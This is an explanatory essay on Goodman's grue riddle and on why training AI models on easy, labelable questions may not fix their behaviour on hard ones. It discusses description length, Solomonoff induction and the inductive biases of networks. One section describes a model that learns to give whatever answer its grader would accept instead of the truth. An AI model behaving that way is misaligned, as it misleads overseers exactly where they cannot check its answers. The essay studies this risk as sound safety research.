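# Goodman's Grue Problem and Generalization from Easy to Hard Questions: Which Language Makes a Rule Simple?

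## The grue problem and its counterpart for hard questions

The grue problem, also known as the new riddle of induction, is a puzzle about which patterns in past observations support predictions about new cases. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave it its best-known form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), with an example about the colour of emeralds. A version of the problem arises in machine learning, where developers often train an AI model on questions that people can answer reliably and then use it on questions that people cannot. Many rules fit the easy questions equally well, and some of them give wrong answers on the hard ones.

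Goodman's puzzle shows that which of two rules is simpler depends on the language they are written in. This is a problem for the hope that a model will learn the simplest rule that fits, and that this will be the rule the trainers wanted. A neural network does not obviously have a language, let alone English, so it matters what serves as a network's language and whether it favours the rule the trainers wanted.

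### Green emeralds and grue emeralds

Suppose a gemmologist has examined a great many emeralds before some time *t*, and every one of them was green. The notebook seems to support the generalization that all emeralds are green, and with it the prediction that the next emerald, first examined after *t*, will be green as well. Goodman now brings in two new predicates:

- A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue.
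- A thing is *bleen* if someone examines it before *t* and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is green.

An object does not have to change colour to be grue. A green emerald that the gemmologist examined last year is grue and stays grue. An emerald that remains unexamined until after *t* is grue only if it is blue.

Every emerald in the notebook was green and was examined before *t*, so every one was also grue. The generalization "all emeralds are grue" therefore has exactly as many supporting instances as "all emeralds are green", and neither has any counterexamples. But an emerald first examined after *t* is grue only if it is blue, so the two generalizations predict different colors for it. The entry *Nelson Goodman* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one could define infinitely many predicates on the same pattern, each with its own incompatible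 prediction.

Goodman's problem differs from David Hume's. Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past regularities do not by themselves justify any prediction about the future. Goodman accepted that nobody could supply the missing justification, and thought it a mistake to keep asking for one. His problem arises even if we grant that people extend past regularities to new cases, because the notebook contains more than one regularity and people extend only some of them. In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Scorzato (2025) therefore treats this as a problem about how science works. We might have to live without justified expectations about the future, but science needs to be able to separate its serious generalizations from the silly ones.

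Goodman also gave more ordinary examples. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son does not support the claim that all the men in the room are third sons. The two inferences have the same grammatical form, so their form cannot explain why only the first is good. Goodman called a predicate *projectible* if its observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones. "Green" is projectible and "grue" presumably is not, and the riddle is to explain why.

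### Why it does not help that grue mentions a time

Most people's first reaction is that grue is a cheat because its definition contains a date. Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of science who worked on a formal theory of induction, similarly proposed in 1947 that only purely qualitative predicates are fit for induction, meaning those whose definitions refer to no particular time or place.

Goodman's answer was that the date comes from the choice of vocabulary. Imagine speakers whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen", and who have to explain our words to one another. For them a thing is green if someone examines it before *t* and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. A thing is blue if someone examines it before *t* and it is bleen, or if nobody does and it is grue. Now the date sits in the definitions of "green" and "blue". There are only four kinds of stone to check:

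| Stone | In English | In the other language |
|---|---|---|
| Examined before *t* | green | grue |
| Examined before *t* | blue | bleen |
| Not examined before *t* | green | bleen |
| Not examined before *t* | blue | grue |

A speaker of the other language who expects new emeralds to be like the old ones expects them to be grue. To that speaker, the English speaker predicts a strange switch at *t*, from grue emeralds to bleen ones. The definitions in the two languages mirror each other exactly, so their form alone gives no reason to prefer "green" for making predictions.

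Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, describe how someone could perceive the world in terms of grue. Their character Tamara perceives emeralds through a sensor that combines a clock with a colour detector and registers only whether a thing is grue. Nothing about such a sensor is physically odd, so an instrument can classify things as grue just as a language can. Tamara has to learn the date before she can work out that her emeralds are green. Thorn and Schurz think she should still predict that the rest are green, since her grounds are as good as anyone's. They also imagine an agent for whom grue and bleen are basic in both perception and thought, and use it to argue against a rival theory on which the predicate to project is the one that the agent knows about without first knowing which things belong to the sample. On that theory, this agent should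 project grue.

None of this makes it sensible to expect blue emeralds. Neth points out in *Goodman’s New Riddle of Induction Explained in Words of One Syllable* that if we met people who were used to grue, at most one side would be right about the next emerald, but it would be hard to find a reason for our prediction that they could not also give for theirs. Goodman based his own answer on the words' history of use, which he called entrenchment, and not on their form.

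### Simplicity and description length

Learning theory, the mathematical study of how far one can generalize from data, has a standard reply to this problem. As *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) explains, the reply is to apply Occam's razor and choose the simplest explanation that fits the data. A learner that behaves this way has a *simplicity preference*. The preference need not be deliberate, since a training procedure may just tend to produce simple rules.

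Preferring simple rules requires a measure of simplicity. The usual one is *description length*, the number of bits in the shortest statement of a rule in a given language. In English, the rule that emeralds are green is shorter than the rule that they are grue, which needs two colours, a condition and a date. A preference for short rules therefore favours the conclusion everyone wants, that emeralds are green.

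But which statement is shortest depends on the language. In the language that treats "grue" as a basic word, "all emeralds are grue" is the short statement, and "all emeralds are green" has to include the condition and the date. For this reason, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes the new riddle as one that the Occam's razor answer to Hume does not solve. It also gives the example of a programming language that has no built-in multiplication, only the function F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy. Multiplication is still possible in that language, because xy = (F(x, y) + F(x, x) − 33x + y)/2, but it takes a line of algebra instead of one symbol. A learner that preferred short programs in that language would try F before multiplication.

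The *reference language* is the language in which description length is measured. A rule's description length can differ between two general-purpose programming languages by only a limited amount, though that limit can be large. For a neural network, the term has to cover whatever makes some rules easy for the network to represent and others hard, since no one gives the network an explicit vocabulary.

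### Training on easy questions

A modern language model learns in stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict text from a very large general collection, and in doing so learns a good deal about the world. In *fine-tuning*, it trains further on a much smaller set of examples of a particular behaviour, such as questions paired with correct answers. Someone has to label these examples correctly.

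Collecting correct answers to hard questions is slow and expensive, and it often fails. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, cite a finding that even PhD holders and PhD students can err on as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems that have an objective answer. So they tested *easy-to-hard generalization*, which is how well a model does on hard questions after training only on easy ones. In one collection of school science questions, easy meant grades three to five and hard meant grade eight. In a collection of arithmetic word problems, easy meant two or three steps of reasoning and hard meant six to eleven. These questions stood in for ones that experts struggle to answer, because the researchers needed known answers to mark the results.

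In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents that do research on the safety of other AI systems. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Training directly on human approval would then teach the agent to repeat the flaws. They discuss two remedies. One is to help people judge the hard task itself, and the other is to train the agent on a related task that is easier to supervise. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will then be good at designing a new experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a speaker from the same institute described the default approach as training where there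 are ways to verify the answers, using the model where there are none, and sort of hoping that it works out.

"Hard" here means hard to label, which is not the same as hard to do. Bowkis and colleagues use the example of writing, which models have become good at. Readers can tell good prose from bad, so writing gives a reliable training signal. They therefore think training on similar tasks explains this success better than skill spreading from checkable tasks to vague ones, as some people believe. They consider it weak evidence about tasks where readers can't tell good work from bad.

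### Difficulty in the place of time

Goodman needed only one example to show that a problem exists, and Scorzato stresses that a solution to grue alone would not solve the riddle. The riddle depends on a line that separates all the observed cases from some of the cases one cares about, but that line does not have to be a date. It can be a level of difficulty.

Let *f* be the intended rule, the one the trainers want, which gives the correct answer to easy and hard questions alike. Let *d*(*x*) be the difficulty of question *x*, and let τ be the difficulty of the hardest question in training. Take any other rule *e* that differs from *f* on at least one question harder than τ. Then define

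g(x) = f(x) if d(x) ≤ τ, and g(x) = e(x) if d(x) > τ.

*g* and *f* give the same answer to every training question. If the labels are correct, both score perfectly, and more easy questions will not distinguish them. A rule like *g*, which agrees with *f* on every easy question but differs on at least one hard one, is a *grue-like rule*. With only ten hard yes-or-no questions, grue-like rules can produce 1,023 patterns of answers.

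*Law without law* (2017), a paper on the foundations of physics, contains an earlier construction of the same kind. There *f* is a yes-or-no test on a growing string of observations. A second test, f′, equals *f* while the string is no longer than some huge number N, and equals 1 − f once it is longer. The two definitions are symmetric, as in Goodman's problem, because one can just as well start from f′ and define *f* as "f′ up to N, and 1 − f′ beyond it". The paper's answer is that its theorem about prediction concerns the long run, and with enough observations the string outgrows N and the two tests give opposite answers. Easy training data has no such long run, because all of it lies on the easy side of τ, however much there is.

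Any rule that agrees with *f* on the easy questions fits the formula for *g*, because we can let *e* be that rule. The formula therefore makes even a natural rule look like the intended rule with an exception added. So the fact that a rule can be written as "*f* up to τ, something else afterwards" is no evidence that it is long or contrived. Grue-like rules come in at least three sorts, which differ a good deal in how long or contrived they are.

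*An arbitrary switch.* A shop till might add correctly as long as every price is below 57 and otherwise print a total of 5. The philosopher Saul Kripke invented this kind of addition and named it "quus". The natural description of this rule is "*f* plus an exception". In ordinary terms, the description has to include addition, the threshold and what happens beyond it, so a preference for short descriptions in anything like those terms would count against the rule.

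A shortcut can work on easy problems and fail on harder ones. Some children subtract by taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column. For 58 − 23 this gives 35, which is right, but for 42 − 18 it gives 36 instead of 24. If the teacher sets only problems that need no borrowing, the child gets full marks. The child is consistently following a wrong rule, not being careless. Brown and Van Lehn, who studied where such errors come from, drew on diagnostic programs that had analysed thousands of pupils' answers and produced a large catalogue of precisely defined subtraction "bugs". The child's rule is also shorter than correct subtraction, which can be described as the shortcut plus an exception for columns where the upper digit is smaller. A preference for simple rules can therefore favour the wrong rule even when both are stated in plain English.

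A network may use shortcuts that a person would not think of. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connects Goodman's riddle with the discovery that image-recognition networks rely partly on features that people find incomprehensible. People notice that green things resemble one another because recognising green things was useful to our ancestors. A network has no such ancestry, so it may group things by other similarities.

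A model might learn the rule "give the answer the grader would accept" instead of "tell the truth." Suppose the grader asks what happens if you break a mirror. A model that reports the truth will answer that nothing happens, and so will a model that works out what the grader most likely believes, provided the grader is not superstitious. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* uses this example to show that a satisfied grader cannot tell which of the two models answered. The rules give different answers only where the grader is wrong, so τ here is the point at which the grader's judgement fails. The first rule is short because the grader's own limits set τ, so the rule doesn't have to mention it.

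The same essay notes that if the trainers mislabel even one question in a long list, the training data favours the grader-tracking rule, which they do not want, because the truthful rule does not match the incorrect label. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* treats this kind of outcome as a natural way for generalization from answerable questions to fail, with the model giving human-like answers even where it knows of a better one.

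The switch looks most like grue, and an ordinary preference for simplicity works best against it. That isn't reassuring, because the shortcut and the grader-tracking rule are more likely to cause trouble, and pointing out that *g* has a strange-looking definition doesn't help much against them.

### Where difficulty is unlike time

Everyone can agree on whether an examination took place before or after *t*, but difficulty increases gradually. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks from the recorded answers of several thousand language models. They used a method from educational testing in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−β)). When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half, and for a question one unit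 harder it is about 27%. The curve is smooth, with no point that separates easy questions from hard ones. Kordi and colleagues divided each benchmark into ten equal groups, which is convenient for an experiment, but the number ten was their choice. Any threshold τ is somewhat artificial in the same way.

Difficulty also differs between people and models. The same team compared their model-based difficulty scores with human measures such as school grade, answer length and number of reasoning steps, and found mostly weak correlations. The strongest was 0.56, for answer length in one set of mathematics problems. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 in one mathematics benchmark and −0.08 in another. A set of questions that are easy for people will therefore usually include some that are hard for models.

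This affects which grue-like rules can get through training. A training set chosen because people could label it will probably include some questions that are hard for the model, so training will penalise a rule that goes wrong on those. Training does not penalise a rule that goes wrong only on questions that are hard for the labellers, because those questions were left out of the set. The *d* in the formula therefore has to be difficulty for the labellers, or something that follows it closely. Grader-tracking rules satisfy this condition automatically.

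Finally, hard questions, unlike unexamined emeralds, are available now, and sometimes somebody can answer them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to use this. Researchers can choose tasks that are easy for experts to judge but hard for everyone else, train the model on feedback from non-experts, and have experts mark the results. Or they can use research problems that people solved only after the model's training data ends, so the answers exist but the model has not seen them. In both cases, the experimenters can test the model beyond τ and see whether it learned *f*.

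They can do so only for questions that somebody can eventually answer, and the questions that motivate this work may not be among them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that one cannot measure generalization to a task without being able to evaluate performance on it. Goodman's gemmologist can settle the matter by looking at the next emerald after time *t*, but a wrong answer to a hard question can look just like a right one.

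## Description length and the choice of language

No number of easy questions can separate *f* from *g*. If a learner ends up with *f*, it must be because of what it preferred before training, and the usual hope is that it preferred short rules. We can quantify that preference and see how much it explains.

### What twenty bits are worth

A *prior* is the probability that a learner gives to each rule before seeing any data. To favour short rules, one can set

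P(h) = 2^(−L(h)),

where L(h) is the description length of rule *h* in the reference language. Every extra bit halves the probability. As Rathmanner and Hutter explain in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), this is the chance of writing one particular program of L(h) bits by tossing a coin for each bit.

Learning from data then works by elimination. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, describes it as removing the rules that contradict an observation and dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again. Easy questions remove a great many rules in this way. But *f* and *g* both survive every easy question, and the division changes both by the same factor. After *m* easy questions, the odds are

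P(f | data) / P(g | data) = P(f) / P(g) = 2^(L(g) − L(f)).

The number *m* does not appear on the right-hand side. Mislabelled easy questions make no difference either, because *f* and *g* give the same answer to every easy question, so a wrong label counts equally against both.

Suppose that *g* takes 20 more bits to state than *f*, to cover the threshold and what happens beyond it. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, the odds are about a million to one for *f*, and they are the same after one easy question as after a billion. Even if there are 1,023 rivals, one for each wrong pattern of answers to ten hard questions, and each takes 20 extra bits, the odds for *f* against all of them together are about a thousand to one.

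A second language has as its basic words *g* and its mirror image *b*, which gives *e*'s answers up to τ and *f*'s answers beyond it. These words correspond to grue and bleen. In this language *g* is a single word, while *f* has to be written as "*g* up to τ, and *b* beyond it". If the condition takes 20 bits here too, the odds are about a million to one in favor of *g*. A learner with this language uses the same formula and data as the first learner and also gets a perfect score in training, but the two are almost certain of different answers on the hard questions where the rules differ.

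### Two emeralds

*Gruesome predictions* (Neth, 2026) produces the reversal without measuring anything in bits. Its example has two emeralds, each either green (G) or blue (B), so there are four possible sequences: GG, GB, BG and BB. An emerald is grue here if it is green and observed first, or blue and observed second, and bleen otherwise. Both emeralds are therefore grue in the sequence GB and bleen in BG.

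Someone who knows nothing about emeralds might spread the probability evenly, and there are several ways to do so:

| What gets equal probability | GG | GB | BG | BB | Second green, given first green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sequence | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Each possible number of green emeralds | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Each possible number of grue emeralds | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

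The last column is the probability of GG divided by the probability that the first emerald is green, which is 1/2 in every row. In the second row this is (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, so a green emerald makes another green one more likely. In the third row it is (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3, so a green emerald makes another green one less likely. Neither prior favours a colour before any emerald is observed. They differ only in which sequences count as uniform, which depends on whether the emeralds are described in terms of green or grue.

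The first row shows why a learner can't avoid Goodman's problem by having no preference among sequences. If every sequence is equally probable, the emeralds' colors are like independent tosses of a fair coin. After the first 99 of 100 emeralds are green, the chance that the last one is green is still one half.

A standard way to rule out the third row is to require *exchangeability*, which means that the probability of a sequence depends only on how many emeralds of each colour it contains, not on their order. Both priors pass with two emeralds, but with three the grue prior fails, because it gives GBB a probability of 1/4 and BBG only 1/12. But one can also state the requirement in terms of grue and bleen, and then the ordinary prior fails. Exchangeability also means that a learner can't learn an alternating pattern such as GBGBGB. After any number of alternating emeralds, the learner still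 expects green with a probability of about one half.

Neth considers a reason for preferring the green version that doesn't depend on anyone's vocabulary. If someone draws emeralds at random, and an emerald's colour has nothing to do with when it is drawn, then GB and BG should be equally likely. He allows that a committed subjectivist could still decline to break the tie. The reason seems fairly good for emeralds, but it doesn't apply to questions, because the trainers sort the training questions by difficulty instead of drawing them at random from easy and hard ones together. The dispute between *f* and *g* is about whether the right description of the answers changes with difficulty.

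### The invariance theorem

The theory of description length has a well-known result that seems to limit the damage. Call a programming language *universal* if one can write any computable procedure in it, and let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program in language U that produces *x*. The *invariance theorem* states that for any two universal languages U and V there is a number *c* such that

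|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

The proof takes a few lines:

1. Write an interpreter for V in U, which is a U-program that reads V-programs and carries them out. Let its length be *i* bits.
2. Take the shortest V-program for *x*, which has K_V(x) bits, and put the interpreter in front of it. The result is a U-program for *x*, so K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + i.
3. An interpreter in the other direction, of length *j*, gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + j.
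4. Let *c* be the larger of *i* and *j*. Neither interpreter depends on *x*, so the same *c* works for everything.

This *c* is the *translation constant*. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate its effect with an attempt to cheat. Someone invents a programming language in which the variable j already contains a long, complicated string, so that "print j" is a very short description of it. But when the program is compiled into the computer's own assembly language, the compiled code has to include the whole string, so the inventor has only moved the string's length into the language.

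To choose between *f* and *g*, however, we need to know which has the shorter description, and the theorem limits only how much each length can change. Suppose *g* is 20 bits longer than *f* in U. In V, *f* may be up to *c* bits longer than in U and *g* up to *c* bits shorter, so the gap can fall from 20 bits to 20 − 2*c*. The theorem therefore guarantees that *f* remains shorter only if *c* is less than 10 bits. Even a tiny interpreter of 100 bytes is 800 bits long.

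Even a small *c* can reverse which rule is shorter. An English speaker and a speaker of the grue language can translate everything by defining two words. Those definitions take as many bits as stating the switch, which is also what made *g* longer than *f*. If that number is 20, then *c* is about 20, and the gap can fall to −20, as it did in the example. In a case built on Goodman's pattern, the translation constant is as large as the gap because both are the number of bits needed to state the switch.

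Muhlstein proves a more general version, in which any finite set of rules that fit a finite body of data can be put in any order of length by choosing a suitable universal language. Measuring in the simplest language doesn't help, because each language is the simplest by its own measure, since the others need an interpreter and so come out longer.

According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), specialists deal with this by proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine and stating probabilities only up to a constant factor. A universal machine is the hardware counterpart of a universal language, and the choice between machines raises the same problem. A difference of *c* bits in length is a factor of 2^c in probability, so even odds of a million to one are a constant factor and, by the field's convention, too small to count as a result.

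### Grue as a small-*n* effect

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson grants that vocabulary could matter to someone who uses Occam's razor to predict the colour of emeralds. But he thinks it matters less as learning problems get bigger, and he calls grue a "small-n effect", where *n* is the size of the problem, for instance the number of bits needed to write down one question.

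His argument uses a theorem about *PAC learning*, short for "probably approximately correct". A learner has a finite class H of candidate rules, one of which is right, and picks any member of H that fits all *m* training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule is wrong on at most a share ε of new cases, provided that

m ≥ (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ).

It takes about log₂|H| bits to name a rule in H, and each additional bit adds (ln 2)/ε to the number of examples needed. Suppose the learner considers all rules up to some maximum length, and an awkward vocabulary forces it to raise that maximum by 20 bits. With a tolerated error rate of ε = 1%, the learner needs about 1,400 more examples. That is a large increase for a problem that would otherwise need a few hundred examples, but a negligible one for a problem whose rules take a million bits and which needs some 70 million examples anyway.

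Aaronson allows that the wrong vocabulary might make descriptions ten times as long, if one had to write "grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards" whenever one meant green. In a language that permits definitions, one can define green once, which adds a fixed number of bits. In both cases, the vocabulary doesn't affect whether description length grows polynomially or exponentially with *n*, which is what complexity theorists care about most.

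Aaronson makes an exception for languages with different expressive power. One language may allow statements about all objects at once, while another only allows statements about particular objects, joined with "and", "or" and "not". Some descriptions are exponentially longer in the second language. In Aaronson's comparison, someone who has never learned about differential equations would see Newton's mechanics as an enormous table of ready-made solutions, no more elegant than Ptolemy's epicycles.

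This exception matters more for hard questions than grue-like vocabulary does. In a language that can express "repeat this for every column", one statement of the procedure for subtraction with borrowing covers numbers of any length. A language without repetition needs another clause for each column, so its rule for three-digit numbers is shorter than its rule for ten-digit numbers. If all the training problems have three digits, a learner that uses this language and prefers short rules gains nothing by choosing a rule that covers longer numbers. The gap in rule length between the two languages grows with the problems instead of staying constant, because each added column requires another clause in the second language.

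### When no hard question enters training

The PAC theorem has a short proof, which can be applied to *g*. A rule is bad here if it is wrong on more than a share ε of cases. The probability that a particular bad rule fits all *m* examples is less than (1 − ε)^m. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that at least one of them fits all the examples is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m. Since (1 − ε)^m is at most e^(−εm), this probability is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting that bound equal to δ and solving for *m* gives the formula.

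The proof assumes that the training examples and the new cases come from the same probability distribution. If they do, and 1% of the questions are hard ones that *g* gets wrong, then *g* fits 1,000 training examples with probability 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. But if the training questions are all easy, *g* fits them with probability 1, whatever *m* is. Its error rate on easy questions is zero, so it is not a bad rule by the theorem's standard. The guarantee still holds, but only for new questions that are also easy.

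Aaronson regards the single distribution as the model's most serious drawback. He writes that the model describes a student who crams for an exam by solving last year's problems, but not an Einstein making predictions about phenomena unlike anything yet observed. He considers finding a good mathematical model of the second kind of learning an open problem. His reply to Goodman is sound for learners who eventually meet the cases on which the rules disagree. When the hard questions never enter training, *n* and *m* can both grow without limit while the number of examples that distinguish the rules stays at zero.

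A learner would not need many labeled hard questions to correct a bad choice of language, but it could not correct the mistake without some data that distinguishes *f* from *g*. Suppose it starts at a million to one against *f* and then gets hard questions on which *f* and *g* differ, with labels that are right nine times in ten. Each label that agrees with *f* multiplies the odds of *f* by nine, and each label that agrees with *g* divides them by nine. Since 9^7 is about 4.8 million, *f* takes the lead once seven more labels agree with *f* than with *g*, which takes about nine questions on average.

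A measure of simplicity that ignores vocabulary might do better. Learning theory has one, the *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. The VC dimension of a class of rules is the size of the largest set of cases on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. It depends only on the answers the rules give, so renaming the predicates doesn't change it. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, argues that it gives a real but qualified justification for preferring simplicity, because a simpler class comes with better guarantees.

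But it does not favour green over grue. Take the class with two rules, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are blue". It allows either answer for one emerald, but only two of the four possible patterns of answers for two emeralds, so its VC dimension is 1. The class with "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are bleen" allows the same number of patterns, so its VC dimension is also 1. Sterkenburg stresses that the guarantees are relative to the chosen class, and that prior knowledge has to guide the choice. Like Aaronson's guarantees, they also require training examples and new cases to come from the same distribution.

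In *Law without law*, the physicist Markus Müller answers the problem of a test that flips after N observations by appealing to the long run, but his theorem also gives a rate. The probabilities of an exception to a regularity add up to a finite total over all future steps, and this total tends to be smaller for tests with short descriptions. Müller picks an N that is hard to describe, so the flipping test has a long description. He therefore expects the ordinary regularity to be more probable at the point where the two diverge. The flipping regularity would become more probable only well after N, and only if the observer had seen the flip.

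That expectation again depends on a language in which the ordinary test is the short one, and Müller does not claim that any language is correct. His theory allows any universal machine, provided one doesn't switch machines as data comes in, and predicts only what all of them agree on. He notes that the choice of machine can give a particular next observation almost any probability. The machines need not agree on the first case after N, so the theory makes no definite prediction there. Müller can accept that because he is interested in what observers see in the long run, but the problem for a model trained on easy questions is what it does just past the threshold.

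Another theorem in the same paper shows that the symmetry is exact. Any computable, reversible relabelling of the observations that keeps them in order maps the set of all priors that universal machines can generate onto itself. Swapping "green" and "blue" after the Nth observation is one such relabelling. So for every universal prior that favours green over grue, another favours grue over green by the same odds.

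### Does universal induction solve the problem?

Some researchers think that the theory of description length already contains an answer to Goodman. *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, weights every hypothesis that a computer could run by 2^(−K), where K is the hypothesis's description length, and predicts with the weighted average. Rathmanner and Hutter show that if the observations follow a computable rule whose shortest program has K bits, the probabilities that the method gives to wrong answers add up to at most K ln 2 over the entire infinite sequence. A language in which the true rule is 20 bits longer raises this limit by about 14, which is equivalent to fourteen mistakes made with full confidence.

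Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, lists grue among the problems that Solomonoff's theory overcomes, according to arguments and proofs in an earlier paper of his. He adds that these arguments have probably not yet convinced the scientific world and that a fuller discussion might reveal a problem with them. In his version of the example, emeralds found after 2020 are blue, a prediction that emeralds found since then have refuted. Solomonoff's method overcomes grue in the same way, by predicting the next observation, receiving the true one and adjusting. Without true answers beyond τ, the limit of fourteen mistakes no longer applies, because nothing corrects the first mistake and the method can repeat it on every hard question.

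Two years later Rathmanner and Hutter argued that Solomonoff induction solves the problem of inductive inference. They work through a different puzzle, whether a white sock is evidence that all ravens are black, but their long discussion of the choice of machine also applies to grue. They concede that for any string, however complicated, some universal machine gives it a description length of 1. They regard such machines as pathological and assume a *natural* one, without extreme built-in biases. They suggest that a natural machine should have a short interpreter on some reference machine that everybody accepts. But they admit that no such reference machine exists, and that choosing the most natural one for the purpose would be circular. Hutter had called identifying natural machines the most important open problem about universal induction and probably the hardest. According to *Law without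 law*, it is also impossible in principle to be neutral by averaging over all machines.

Even with an agreed reference machine, the test would be too coarse to exclude grue. It can exclude a machine with a million arbitrary bits in its hardware, because the interpreter has to contain those bits. But a machine that differs from the reference only in having grue and bleen as basic terms needs an interpreter about 20 bits long, so any threshold high enough to admit ordinary programming languages would admit that machine too.

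Rathmanner and Hutter's other reply is that the choice of machine matters only when there is little data, because predictions from different machines converge as observations accumulate. One can lengthen the data by putting everything science already knows in front of it. Any two machines will nearly agree after enough data, but how much is enough depends on the machines, and Muhlstein's theorem about finite data shows that no amount is enough for every pair. The agreement is also only about the next item in the sequence, and in a sequence of easy questions the next item is another easy question. Background knowledge can still help if it includes cases on which *f* and *g* differ or if it makes *f* shorter to state. The second possibility concerns conditional description length, which pretraining can change.

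*Solomonoff induction* (2026) is more sceptical of the theory. It accepts the invariance theorem but points out that the theorem does not come close to showing that two universal priors make the same predictions. It also questions whether simplicity explains the method's success. A universal prior predicts well because it *dominates* every rival of the same general kind, which means that it gives any sequence at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the rival gives it. Its predictions can therefore never be too much worse than the rival's. A prior that gives extra weight to grue also dominates its rivals, but with different fractions. On this view it is unclear what Occam's razor adds to the explanation, so the theory offers little support for building a simplicity preference into a practical learning algorithm.

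*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) starts from two familiar objections to Solomonoff's theory, that its prior depends on the choice of machine and that nobody can compute it. The standard answer to the first is that predictions converge with more data, and the standard answer to the second is to use computable approximations. These answers are incompatible because computable approximations lose the universal convergence. A neural network is at most a computable approximation, so the theory doesn't guarantee that the effect of a poor choice of language will disappear, even with unlimited data.

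*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, 2015) shows how much harm a universal prior can do when the learner's own behaviour limits what it observes. The paper is about AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which uses a universal prior to predict the consequences of its actions and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. For any computable policy, however bad, Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives it zero reward for ever once it departs from the policy. They give this environment a weight of one half and share a small remaining weight among all the others. This prior is still universal because every computable environment has some weight.

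An agent that starts with the dogmatic prior will follow the policy unless it expects the policy to earn almost no reward, in which case it has little to lose by departing from it. Since it never departs otherwise, it never finds out that departing would have been harmless. A predictor in Solomonoff's setting cannot get stuck in this way, because it sees the next observation whatever it predicted. Training on easy questions alone is closer to AIXI's situation. The model may have a strong and mistaken expectation about hard questions, and the training data contains no hard questions that would correct it.

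## What architecture and input encoding make simple

An untrained neural network has many adjustable weights but no written rules whose bits we could count. Training changes the weights step by step until the outputs match the labels. When two rules both fit the labels, the simpler one for the network is the one that training reaches first or that needs smaller weights.

How simple a rule is for a neural network depends on the operations the network's layers can carry out, how questions are encoded as numbers, where training starts, and how it proceeds. Together, these serve as the reference language.

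Something similar holds for people. Endress (2023), in *In defense of epicycles*, argues that what people find easy to learn depends on the mental operations they happen to have and has little to do with formal simplicity. People notice mirror symmetry in a figure more readily than two copies of one shape, although mirroring takes an extra step. Seven-month-old babies pick up the pattern in syllables like "dubaba" and recognise it in new syllables, but adults fail to learn the same kind of pattern when it runs over nouns and verbs, as in noun-noun-verb. The pattern is equally short in both cases, so finding out which patterns are easy to learn requires studying the learner.

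Rules that people would find bizarre can be simple for a network. In *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, Mitchell and Bowers (2020) trained a network on English sentences with a marker at a random point. After the marker, they replaced every word with another from a fixed, randomly shuffled list, which is about as close to a grue language as real text allows. The network then had to choose between the stand-ins for a singular and a plural verb just after the marker. It was right 75.6% of the time, against 79.3% for a network trained on ordinary English, and the difference was not statistically significant. The switch in vocabulary was clearly no great obstacle, but the training text included both sides of the marker, so the experiment doesn't show which rule a network picks when it sees only one side.

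### The preference for low degree

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied networks whose inputs are lists of *d* numbers, each either 1 or −1. They withheld some combinations, trained a model until it fit all the others, and then looked at its outputs on the withheld combinations.

Any rule on such inputs is a sum of products of the inputs, each with a coefficient. The *degree* of the rule is the number of inputs in its longest product. For example, the majority vote of three voters is

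(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2,

which has degree 3. Abbe and colleagues found that several kinds of model tend to learn the *minimum-degree interpolator*. Of all the rules that fit the training data, this is the one that puts the least weight on the longest products, then on the next longest, and so on.

They work through the majority vote with one gap in the data: voters 1 and 2 never both vote no. The minimum-degree rule is then

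(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2,

which has degree 2 and agrees with the majority on every vote in the training data. If voters 1 and 2 do both vote no and voter 3 votes yes, it gives (−1 − 1 + 2 + 1 + 1)/2 = 1, so the motion passes with one vote out of three. "Side with the majority" is the shorter rule in English, but in the language of polynomials it is the longer one.

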